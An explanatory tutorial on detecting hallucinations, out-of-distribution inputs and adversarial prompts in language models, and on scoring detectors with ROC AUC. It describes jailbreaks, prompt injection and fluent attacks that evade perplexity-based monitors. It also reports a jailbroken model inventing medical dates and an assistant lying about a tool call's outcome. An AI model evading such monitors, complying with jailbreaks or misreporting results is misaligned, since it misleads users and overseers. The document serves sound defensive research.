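# Detecting hallucinations, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial attacks in language models, and scoring the detectors with ROC AUC

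## How a detector turns a language model's behaviour into an alarm

A detector is a program that runs alongside a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, and flags prompts or answers that seem abnormal. Researchers build detectors to catch false answers, inputs unlike those the developers had in mind, and inputs written to mislead the model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat all three as problems of robustness in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*.

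The machinery is much the same in each case. The detector assigns a number, the detector score, to a prompt or an answer, and an alarm goes off if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator has chosen. The convention throughout is that a higher score means more abnormal and that "positive" means abnormal, as a positive test in medicine means disease. (Some papers run the scale the other way, which changes nothing of substance.)

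### What a detector can read

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In English, most tokens are whole words, but in other languages a word can be split into several tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

In their running example, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". The software around the model draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model might next assign .77 to "the", .17 to "your" and .04 to "our". An answer of five hundred tokens takes five hundred rounds of this loop, and no step checks whether the result is true.

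A language model processes text through a series of layers, anywhere from a dozen to a hundred or so. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. Each layer transforms the hidden states it receives and passes them on, and a last step converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

A detector can work from the text, the token probabilities, or the hidden states. A guard model, which is a separate model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, needs only the text. The token probabilities show how probable each token was, which the text does not. For example, the word "all" looks the same whether its probability was .44 or .99. The hidden states hold the intermediate results from which the model computes those probabilities, and a small classifier trained on them (a probe) can sometimes detect information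 that isn't obvious from the text or the probabilities.

The company that runs a model can access its probabilities and hidden states, and so can anyone who downloads a model with public weights (the numbers set during training). Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, used both to build detectors for two families of public-weight models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2.

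A paying customer of a closed model can see much less. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists an option, off by default, that returns the logarithm of each output token's probability. The option does not give the probability of the prompt, and there is no corresponding option for hidden states. Support also varies by model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support the option. Others got the log probability of the chosen token from several GPT-5 versions, but ran into server errors when they requested the log probabilities of other likely tokens.

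A detector may not even receive all the text a model writes. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes settings in which the interface returns those steps encrypted.

An outsider can get around this by scoring the text with a different model. For one of their detectors, Feng and colleagues trained an open model further on safe conversations, then measured how improbable other conversations were under it. This works for any text, regardless of who or what wrote it. But the score measures how unusual the text is under the second model, and doesn't directly measure how uncertain the first model was when it produced the text. That plausibly matters for detecting false answers, though it may not matter much for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

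### Perplexity

The usual way to boil a string of token probabilities down to one number is perplexity. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens of a text, each given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

In words: multiply the probabilities, take one over the product, then take the n-th root. (The same quantity is the exponential of the average negative log probability, which is how software computes it, since a product of thousands of small numbers rounds to zero.)

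Suppose the phrase from *Speech and Language Processing*, "So long and thanks for", continues with "all the". The model gives these two words probabilities of .44 and .77. Their product is about .339, one over that is 2.95, and the square root is 1.7, which is the perplexity. If the phrase continues with "all our" instead, the product is .44 × .04 = .0176 and the perplexity is 7.5. The second continuation is also good English, but the model gave it less probability.

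*Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* describes perplexity as a kind of branching factor, roughly the number of words the model has to choose among at each step. Perplexity is 1 if the model gives every token of the text a probability of 1, and 50,000 if it spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

The n-th root corrects for the length of the text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that each additional token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one, so a long, ordinary letter ends up less probable than a short burst of gibberish. Taking the root puts both on a per-token scale.

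That averaging can hide a few odd tokens, though. A text of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a perplexity of 2. If the probability of one token drops to one in ten thousand, the perplexity rises only to about 2.2, a change much smaller than the ordinary variation between texts. Feng and colleagues ran into this problem with conversations in which an assistant lied about the outcome of a software call, because only a few tokens were odd. Perplexity did better on extreme flattery, where odd tokens appeared throughout the answer.

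Perplexity depends on how many tokens a text contains, and models split text into tokens differently. Jurafsky and Martin therefore recommend it mainly for comparing models that share a tokenizer, the program that does the splitting. For the same reason, a detector threshold tuned on one model's perplexities has no particular meaning for another's.

### From score to alarm

A detector's raw score rarely means much by itself. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, one detector measured how far a conversation's hidden states were from those of the training data, and its scores typically ranged from 50 to 100. The guard model's raw scores were much smaller. Neither scale has a natural threshold for raising an alarm.

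The usual way to set the threshold is to score a sample of traffic known to be harmless and choose a value that only a small, tolerable share exceeds. Feng and colleagues tested on 2,160 safe conversations and allowed 1% of them, or about 22, to raise an alarm. They then counted how many unsafe conversations exceeded the same threshold. A guard model based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the type it had trained on, but only about 31% on average across seven types it had not trained on.

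Each case in such a count falls into one of four outcomes. The invented figures below are for a detector that has scored 1,000 prompts, 50 of them abnormal.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 40 (true alarms) | 10 (misses) | 50 |
| Normal | 95 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The technical names for the four cells are true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Four ratios built from them recur constantly in work on detectors:

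- The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of abnormal cases that raise an alarm: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal cases that raise an alarm: 95 of 950, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 40 of 135, or about 30%.
- Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of all cases that are abnormal: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. In the table, one normal prompt in ten sets the detector off, but seven alarms in ten are false because normal prompts are so much more common. TPR and FPR each use a single row of the table, while precision uses both rows and therefore changes with prevalence even if the detector stays the same.

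Raising the threshold reduces both true and false alarms. If a stricter threshold catches 25 of the 50 abnormal prompts and wrongly flags 19 of the 950 normal ones, the TPR falls to 50% and the FPR to 2%, while precision rises to 57%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms, which the scores don't measure.

Deployed systems show this trade-off. *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology while the model is still producing its answer. They can delay the output for several seconds or block it, and OpenAI acknowledges that they sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially where defence and attack look alike at first. Those interruptions are false positives in the table. OpenAI's interface also has a moderation setting for customers with two modes, "score" and "block", which correspond to the two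 steps of computing a number and acting on it.

A false positive rate of 1% is guaranteed only for the kind of normal traffic used to set the threshold. Feng and colleagues machine-translated harmless conversations into Swahili, and their guard model on its own flagged none of them. When they added the distance score from the hidden states, with the threshold still set to flag 1% of the familiar safe conversations, the combined detector flagged 98.4% of the Swahili ones. The detector was right in the sense that these conversations were unlike its training data, but an operator with Swahili-speaking users would have had to switch it off or retrain it.

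Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so researchers often compare detectors by plotting the true positive rate (TPR) against the false positive rate (FPR) for all thresholds. This plot is the ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

### Where the practice came from

Much of this routine goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which predates today's language models. Hendrycks and Gimpel worked with classifiers, networks that sort an input into one of a fixed set of classes, such as which digit an image shows or whether a film review is favourable. A classifier typically ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into probabilities summing to one. They proposed taking the highest of those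 probabilities and treating a low value as a warning, which could mean that the classifier had got the answer wrong or that the input came from somewhere other than the training data.

This can work even though such probabilities are poor measures of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%, although there was no digit to recognise. But the probabilities tended to be higher still for real digits, so ranking inputs by probability separated this noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. A detector needs only the ranking, because its threshold can be set at whatever probability best separates the two groups.

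The results on text were more mixed. For a simple classifier of film reviews, the top probability separated wrong classifications from right ones with an AUROC of 0.82, and reviews of other products from film reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. For a network that labelled parts of speech and was trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the probabilities separated tweets from newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC was only 0.61 for weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

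Hendrycks and Gimpel also gave reasons for dropping plain accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector gets right. When abnormal cases are scarce, a detector can score well by never raising an alarm. In the invented table, the detector is right 89.5% of the time, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 95% of the time. They instead reported AUROC and a second measure based on precision, and they assembled a set of standard tasks by pairing existing datasets, with one as normal and the other as foreign. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later.

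A classifier chooses once, for example among ten digits or two verdicts, so the probability of that choice can stand for the whole decision. This recipe fits language models less well because they make hundreds of choices in a row, often among several suitable words. When a model gives "all" a probability of .44 and "the" .33, the low top probability may mean only that the sentence could continue well in more than one way.

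## What counts as abnormal, and how each kind becomes a yes-or-no label

Before scoring a detector, researchers have to decide which answers count as false and which prompts count as unfamiliar or hostile. This is harder for a language model, which writes free text in reply to almost anything, than for a classifier of film reviews. The classifier's errors are wrong verdicts, and its unfamiliar inputs are reviews of things other than films. Researchers label language model answers and prompts differently, often while using the same terms.

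### Hallucination: false or unsupported

Suppose a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues point out that researchers would disagree about whether this reply is a hallucination. Those who study summaries might say it is because it contradicts the passage, while those who study general-knowledge questions might say it isn't because it is true.

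Researchers in machine translation first used "hallucination" for translations that had nothing to do with the source sentence. Work on summarization extended it to anything in a summary that the document doesn't support, even if it's true. Then models began to answer questions from memory, with no document, and the word came to mean fluent but false statements about the world.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two meanings down as rules. Split an answer into its separate claims, and compare them with a reference, such as a source document or the short answer that comes with a quiz question. Then:

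- unsupported = 1 if the answer contains a claim that the reference does not support, and 0 otherwise
- false = 1 if the answer contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim (a date, a name, a number) that is untrue, and 0 otherwise

Take the question "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?", with "Jane Austen" as the reference.

| Answer | Unsupported | False |
|---|---|---|
| Jane Austen | 0 | 0 |
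| Jane Austen, who published it in 1813 | 1 | 0 |
| Jane Austen, who published it in 1850 | 1 | 1 |
| Charlotte Brontë | 1 | 1 |

The rules give different labels to the second answer, which is true but adds something the reference leaves out. If the task is to summarize a document, "unsupported" is usually the right rule, since the reader wants to know what the document contains. For quiz questions with two-word reference answers, this rule penalizes true details that are missing from the reference, and Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic labels often contain this error.

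A statement can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a passage that dates Google's founding to 2001. A model that answers 1998 gives the correct year but contradicts the passage. Researchers usually call a contradiction of the source an "intrinsic" hallucination, and a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts an "extrinsic" one. But Hajji and colleagues use "extrinsic" for claims with no grounding in the model's training data, so it helps to check which meaning each paper uses before comparing results.

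Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose settling such cases by having the benchmark's designer specify what counts as true, what information the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim is false. The reply about a fictional character is a hallucination only if the passage about Holmes takes precedence over general knowledge.

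A yes-or-no label has no room for "unknown", so whoever builds the test set has to drop such answers or assign them to one of the two labels. In another example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a model invents a capital for the fictional country Freedonia and gives it a population of two million. A retrieved document states that Freedonia has no real capital, so that claim is false. Nothing confirms or refutes the population figure, so they mark it unknown and don't treat it as a hallucination. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) classes claims that no available source can verify as "factual fabrication", a type of hallucination.

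Some papers use a much broader rule. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, count every response that isn't factually correct as a hallucination. An arithmetic error then gets the same label as an invented court case. Taken literally, the rule also covers "I don't know", which isn't a correct answer to most questions.

Others treat refusals separately. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, counts refusals as incorrect answers but not as hallucinations. If a model has 40 incorrect answers and 10 of them are refusals, its hallucination rate is 30 out of 40. *HalluScore* (2026) labels cautious answers "no hallucination" and uses "hallucination" only for unsupported statements about the world. Hajji and colleagues score an admission of ignorance as correct when the question is about something that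 doesn't exist.

Refusals are easy to recognize, so if they count as positives, a detector may get credit for spotting the phrase "I don't know", which is much easier than spotting a confident falsehood.

### Out-of-distribution: unlike what?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike some reference collection of data, so the term has no meaning until someone names the reference. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OOD data as data collected at a different time from the training data, and possibly under different conditions. That definition works tolerably for a classifier trained on one set of digit images, but it would make practically every prompt to a language model OOD, since users write their prompts after the training data is complete.

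The training data is a poor reference for other reasons too. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues note that companies often keep it secret, that it is too large for computing statistics on it to be practical, and that it is so diverse that a small sample could easily be misleading.

Researchers can be more confident that an input is OOD when they control the model's training data. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. These stories should contain essentially no typos, so misspelled text is almost certainly OOD for this model. To create OOD inputs, the researchers added typos to a chosen share of the words.

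They also put typos into exam questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a public model from Meta. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. It's much less clear that these questions were OOD, because Llama's training text presumably contains many typos. The drop shows that the model is fragile, but a model can be fragile even on kinds of input it has seen many times.

In practice, researchers pick a stand-in for normal use. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) uses the detector's own training set. If a detector was trained on one collection of harmful prompts, a test on another collection counts as "OOD", even though the language model itself may be familiar with those prompts.

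The same prompt can be normal for one system and OOD for another. A request to fix a Python script is ordinary for a general chatbot but odd for a staff helpdesk that answers questions about holiday pay. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) lists changes of language, subject and task among the shifts that can hurt a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference for what is normal has to include the user's goals and how the model interacts with its surroundings. "Delete the old files" is harmless when typed into a chatbot, but the situation is different when the model has access to a company's servers, and a detector that uses only the text would miss that change.

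### Adversarial input: intent

An adversarial input is one that somebody built to make the model do something its developer or user doesn't want. It can look ordinary, and it doesn't have to work, although some definitions require success. The NIST glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so a failed attempt still counts. It defines an adversarial example as a modified input that induces an error or misbehaviour, which excludes failed attempts.

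The glossary defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way applications typically join their designer's instructions to text from less trusted sources. In the broad sense, the untrusted text can come from the user, while in the narrower sense it comes from other material the model reads during its task, such as a web page. Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from adversarial machine learning, so a false answer that no attacker provoked does not count as adversarial.

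Intent also settles some confusing cases, such as typos. Zhang and colleagues describe adversarial robustness as concerning intentionally manipulated prompts, but they also include users' ordinary spelling mistakes. Suresh and colleagues treat typos as OOD. A typo is adversarial if someone made it deliberately to get a forbidden word past a filter. An accidental typo isn't adversarial, though it may be OOD, depending on the reference.

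Nobody can read intent off the text, so datasets label a prompt adversarial if an attack program or a person hired to attack the model produced it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, study prompts in which an attack program has added a suffix to a request. They formally define a message as adversarial if it contains such a suffix and benign if it contains only the request. The request itself can be malicious, so a bare demand for instructions to build a weapon would be "benign", even though a guard model should flag it. "Harmful" and "adversarial" are therefore different labels, and a detector that does well on one may do badly on the other.

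### Hard cases

The table applies the definitions to some awkward cases. For the OOD column, the reference is everyday prompts in English.

| Case | Hallucination | OOD | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer to an ordinary question | Yes | No | No |
| Harmless question in a rare language, answered correctly | No | Yes | No |
| Fluent English jailbreak that obtains accurate but forbidden instructions | No | Possibly not | Yes |
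| Attack that the model refuses | No | Depends on the wording | Yes by intent, no by effect |
| Correct guess | Disputed | No | No |

A model can give a false answer to an ordinary question with no attacker involved. In an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. Models give false answers even to familiar questions, so hallucination can't be defined as a problem of OOD robustness, which is how Zhang and colleagues class it. They may have a point about causes, since models plausibly invent more when a question goes beyond what they have learned.

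A harmless question in a rare language might well lead to a hallucination, because a model's performance can drop abruptly when the language changes. Whether an alarm is correct depends on what the operator wants to detect. The Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues' detector flagged were true positives for unfamiliar inputs, but would have been false positives for attacks.

Suresh and colleagues quote a fluent jailbreak that politely asks for the vaccination history of a man called John Doe, supposedly for a research project he has consented to. Llama 3.1 8B complied and listed vaccines with exact dates. The prompt contained no medical records, so the dates were presumably invented, making the exchange both a successful attack and a hallucination. A similar request with a gibberish suffix could also count as out-of-distribution, which would put it in all three categories.

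*Failed attack.* Suresh and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each of 9,938 jailbreak prompts worked on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the 1,988 prompts they held out for testing, 46% worked against the unmodified model. If only successful attacks count as positives, more than half of these test prompts become negatives.

Successful and failed jailbreaks also looked different inside the model. Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into separate features. Of the 100 features most associated with success, a successful jailbreak activated 10.2 on average and a failed one 5.3. Some of this gap follows from how they picked the features, but successful attacks also activated more features overall. A detector trained on successes might therefore miss failures. That is a problem if the goal is to identify attackers, who may try again with better wording,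 but not if it is only to count harmful answers. Labels based on success also apply only to the model tested, since a prompt that fails on Llama may work on another model.

Suppose a model doesn't know when a minor poet was born, guesses "1871", and is right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts a true statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, on the grounds that the model's reasoning failed. Under the "false" rule of Valjakka and colleagues, the guess is a correct answer. The stricter definition is hard to apply when nobody outside the company can search the training data, and a benchmark that compares answers with an answer key will mark the guess as correct. If an uncertainty-based detector flags it, that counts as a false alarm, even though the model didn't know the answer.

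The first three rows of the table show that no category contains another, since each case can belong to one category alone.

### Are attacks out-of-distribution by definition?

Ganguly and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections are OOD "by definition", because they have to deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses. The claim is attractive because, if it were true, a developer could just describe normal use well and stop collecting examples of attacks. Their detector takes roughly this approach.

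But the definitions don't support this claim. Whether a prompt is adversarial depends on why someone wrote it, and whether it is OOD depends on how it compares with a reference. If the reference contains only acceptable prompts, the claim is true in the sense that no attack comes from the reference distribution. That doesn't help a detector much, because its only input is the text, and a prompt from elsewhere can look just like an acceptable one.

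The mathematics in *Trust The Typical* allows for this. In one case that Ganguly and colleagues analyse, harmful and safe prompts occupy the same regions and differ only in how densely they fill them. The researchers prove that their measurements still differ on average between the two groups. For a single prompt from a shared region, though, a detector can at best estimate the probability that it is harmful.

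Attacks designed to read naturally provide further evidence. Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 prompts from five attack methods and selected an equal number of harmless prompts whose perplexities followed the same distribution as those of the more fluent attacks. With these negatives, perplexity separated attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC within 0.04 of 0.5 on all six models they tried, which is close to chance. This shows that harmless prompts as surprising as the attacks are easy enough to find, but not how well perplexity would work on ordinary traffic, because they chose the prompts to produce this result. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports attacks in plain language whose perplexities were at or below the harmless range.

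The claim is still defensible, because perplexity measures only one way a prompt can be unusual. Alshaalan and Rodrigues detected many of the same attacks by tracking how the model's uncertainty about the next token changed along the prompt. On one model, Llama 2 7B, their method reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for perplexity. Ganguly and colleagues compare prompts by meaning, which perplexity doesn't measure directly.

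Whether a jailbreak counts as OOD also depends on which training data is the reference. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the content of jailbreaks is in-distribution for a base model, which has only learned to predict text, but may be rare in the later training that teaches it to refuse. If so, a jailbreak could correctly be labelled either in-distribution or OOD for the same model.

The claim that attacks are out-of-distribution (OOD) is therefore a hypothesis to test for each attack, reference and measure of strangeness. It seems true of gibberish suffixes and doubtful for a well-written lie. The converse, that OOD inputs are attacks, is plainly false, and Ganguly and colleagues don't assert it. Their OOD class includes off-topic questions, which are usually innocent.

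### Detection as a hypothesis test

Once the labels are fixed, all three problems can be framed as a hypothesis test, which Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) borrow from statistics in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the case is normal, and the alternative, H₁, is that it is abnormal. The detector computes a score and rejects H₀ if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is called the false alarm rate in statistics, and the true positive rate (TPR) is called detection power.

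To set the threshold, Li and colleagues score a calibration set that contains only normal cases. They then turn each new score into a p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (1 + size of the calibration set)

Suppose the calibration set has 999 cases and 19 of them score at least as high as the new case. Then p = 20/1,000 = 0.02. An operator who tolerates false alarms on 5% of normal cases raises an alarm, because 0.02 is below 0.05.

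About 2% of normal cases look at least this abnormal. This is not the probability that the case is normal, which also depends on how common abnormal cases are.

The p-value mostly preserves the order of the scores, so for a single detector it changes little except the scale, but it puts different detectors on the same scale. Li and colleagues wanted to combine several scores and raise an alarm if any of them looked abnormal enough. Without a correction, this causes too many false alarms. If four independent scores each have a 5% false alarm rate, at least one goes off for 18.5% of normal cases. They therefore tighten the cut-offs with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests. This version also works when the scores depend on one another. With a large enough calibration set, the overall false alarm rate then stays below the chosen limit with high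 probability.

The TPR has no matching guarantee. The calibration set contains no abnormal cases, so we can't use it to estimate how many of them the detector will miss. A case that passes may still be abnormal.

The null hypothesis depends on the kind of abnormality. For OOD detection, it is that the input came from the reference distribution. For attacks, it is that the prompt is benign. For hallucination, Li and colleagues use the hypothesis that the *prompt* is unlikely to make the model hallucinate, rather than that a given answer is correct. They sample 20 answers to each prompt and compare each with a reference answer by ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping word sequences. A prompt is normal if at least 18 of the 20 answers score high enough. A prompt with 17 acceptable answers is therefore labeled abnormal, although any one answer to it is probably fine.

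### Units, positives and negatives

Most work on hallucination evaluates individual answers. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), for example, each detector scores each response, and the negatives are correct responses. Work on attacks uses more varied units. Alshaalan and Rodrigues score each prompt and also estimate the token at which the suffix begins. *Breaking the Assumptions* examines a monitor that reads whole conversations. This suits attacks that split a forbidden request into innocent-looking pieces, because none of the individual prompts has to be abnormal. Whether a claim is false can also depend on the history. In an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues, an agent in a simulated world claims to see an object, and the truth of the claim depends on whether the agent picked up a lamp several steps earlier.

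| Kind | Unit judged | Positives | Negatives | Who supplies the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Usually an answer; sometimes a prompt, a single claim or an agent's session | Answers with a false claim, or with one that the source does not support | Correct or supported answers | Human annotators, a word-overlap rule, or a language model acting as judge |
| OOD input | Usually a prompt or conversation | Inputs from another dataset, language or subject | Fresh inputs from the reference distribution | The researcher who chooses the reference |
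| Adversarial input | Prompt, token or session | Prompts from an attack program or a human attacker | Benign prompts, sometimes ones that closely resemble harmful requests | Whoever compiled the dataset, or a judge model if only successful attacks count |

The choice of negatives matters as much as the choice of positives, because AUROC is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. Suppose a detector scores prompts by perplexity, and three attacks score 40, 60 and 80. If the negatives are harmless English prompts that score 10, 20 and 30, every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt, and the AUROC is 1. If the same detector and attacks are tested against harmless multilingual prompts that score 50, 70 and 90, the attack scores higher in three of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.33.

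Some test sets deliberately include hard negatives. XSTest, one of the datasets in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, contains harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, much as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program would. Telling these prompts apart from harmful requests is much harder than when the harmless prompts are on plainly safe topics, such as baking.

The choice of positives has a similar effect. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compares hallucinations at three levels of severity and finds that more severe ones are easier to detect with every statistic it tests. It also counts incoherent, irrelevant and incomplete answers as types of hallucination. One statistic detected incoherent answers almost perfectly, while AUROCs for another type of hallucination fell far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

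An AUROC of 0.80 on one task may reflect more skill than 0.95 on another. In a typical hallucination test, positives and negatives are answers from the same model to the same sort of question, and they differ mainly in whether they are right. In attack and OOD tests, the two groups often differ in several ways. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) motivates its detector by comparing 100 ordinary instructions with 100 attacks made by a program that adds a suffix to a harmful request. The attacks differ from the instructions in subject and also have a suffix, so a detector could succeed by picking up on either difference.

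### Learning from both classes, or from normal data alone

Zhou and colleagues use a single label, "abnormal", for jailbreaks, hallucinations and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. They train classifiers on features of the hidden states from normal and abnormal cases. This two-class approach is natural when examples of both are available. The classifier can learn which differences matter, so it need not flag a harmless prompt just because it is unusual.

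Its weakness is that it learns the difference between two particular samples. For example, the guard model that Feng and colleagues built did far worse on types of unsafe conversation it had not trained on. The drop was smaller in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, where a detector trained on one collection of harmful prompts and tested on others lost 4 to 8 points of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

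A detector fitted only to normal data encounters no attacks or false answers before testing. Ganguly and colleagues fit theirs to safe prompts, so in principle it isn't biased toward any type of attack. But it can't tell dangerous novelty from harmless novelty, and it may flag normal use that its sample missed.

The work needed to collect normal data also differs across the three problems. For OOD detection, the reference collection is normal by definition, so nobody has to label it. For attack detection, someone has to check that the supposedly benign traffic contains no attacks. For hallucination detection, a case is normal only if the answer is right, so someone has to check the answers. This is why Li and colleagues needed reference answers for their calibration set.

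Many detectors of false answers are not trained on either class. Perplexity, for example, uses probabilities that the model computes anyway. The detector of Alshaalan and Rodrigues comes close to this. It takes its baseline from the system prompt, the fixed instructions that precede the user's message, and learns nothing from attacks. But they chose the alarm threshold that worked best on a labelled mixture of attacks and benign prompts. An operator without labelled attacks could reproduce the ranking, and hence the AUROC, but would need another way to choose the threshold.

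## How ROC AUC is computed and what it measures

AUROC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks cases, so nine scores are enough to show how it works. Suppose a detector has scored four abnormal prompts and five normal ones:

- abnormal: 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3
- normal: 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1

### Drawing the curve

The threshold starts above 0.9, where no prompt raises an alarm, so the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are both zero. It then moves down past one score at a time. Each abnormal prompt it passes adds 1/4 to the TPR, and each normal prompt adds 1/5 to the FPR.

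| Threshold just below | Prompt that now raises an alarm | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | abnormal | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | normal | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | abnormal | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | abnormal | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | normal | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | normal | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | abnormal | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.2 | normal | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | normal | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis, forming a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the Second World War, when radar operators had to tell aircraft from noise. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve. At a threshold of 0.55, for example, the detector catches three of the four abnormal prompts and wrongly flags one of the five normal ones.

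### The area, by strips and by pairs

The staircase has five horizontal steps, one for each normal prompt, and each is 0.2 wide. From left to right, their heights are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1. The area under the curve is therefore 0.2 × 3.75 = 0.75.

The other method compares each abnormal prompt's score with each normal prompt's, without drawing a curve. This gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The abnormal prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all five normal ones, those at 0.7 and 0.6 each score higher than four, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The abnormal prompt therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives 0.75 again.

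The two methods always agree. The curve takes a step to the right when the threshold passes a normal prompt, and its height at that moment is the share of abnormal prompts with higher scores. Take the normal prompt at 0.5. Three of the four abnormal prompts score higher, so its strip has an area of 1/5 × 3/4 = 3/20, and the same prompt contributes three winning pairs out of 20. Adding up the strips is just a way of counting the winning pairs. With m abnormal and n normal cases,

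AUROC = (pairs in which the abnormal case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

The numerator of this fraction is called the Mann-Whitney statistic. Statisticians had long used it, or the equivalent Wilcoxon statistic, to test whether values in one group tend to be larger than in another. Radiologists were starting to compare scanners by their ROC curves when Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to them how this statistic is related to the area under the curve. Hanley and McNeil stress that the relationship holds whatever the distribution of the scores.

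Software can count the winning pairs without comparing every pair. It ranks all nine scores from lowest to highest and adds up the ranks of the abnormal ones, here 3 + 6 + 7 + 9 = 25. It then subtracts the smallest total four ranks could have, 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, which leaves the 15 winning pairs.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show that AUROC also equals one minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of each abnormal case in turn. In the example, a threshold of 0.9 flags no normal prompts, thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6 each flag 20% of them, and a threshold of 0.3 flags 60%. The average over these four thresholds is 25%, so the AUROC is 0.75.

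### Ties

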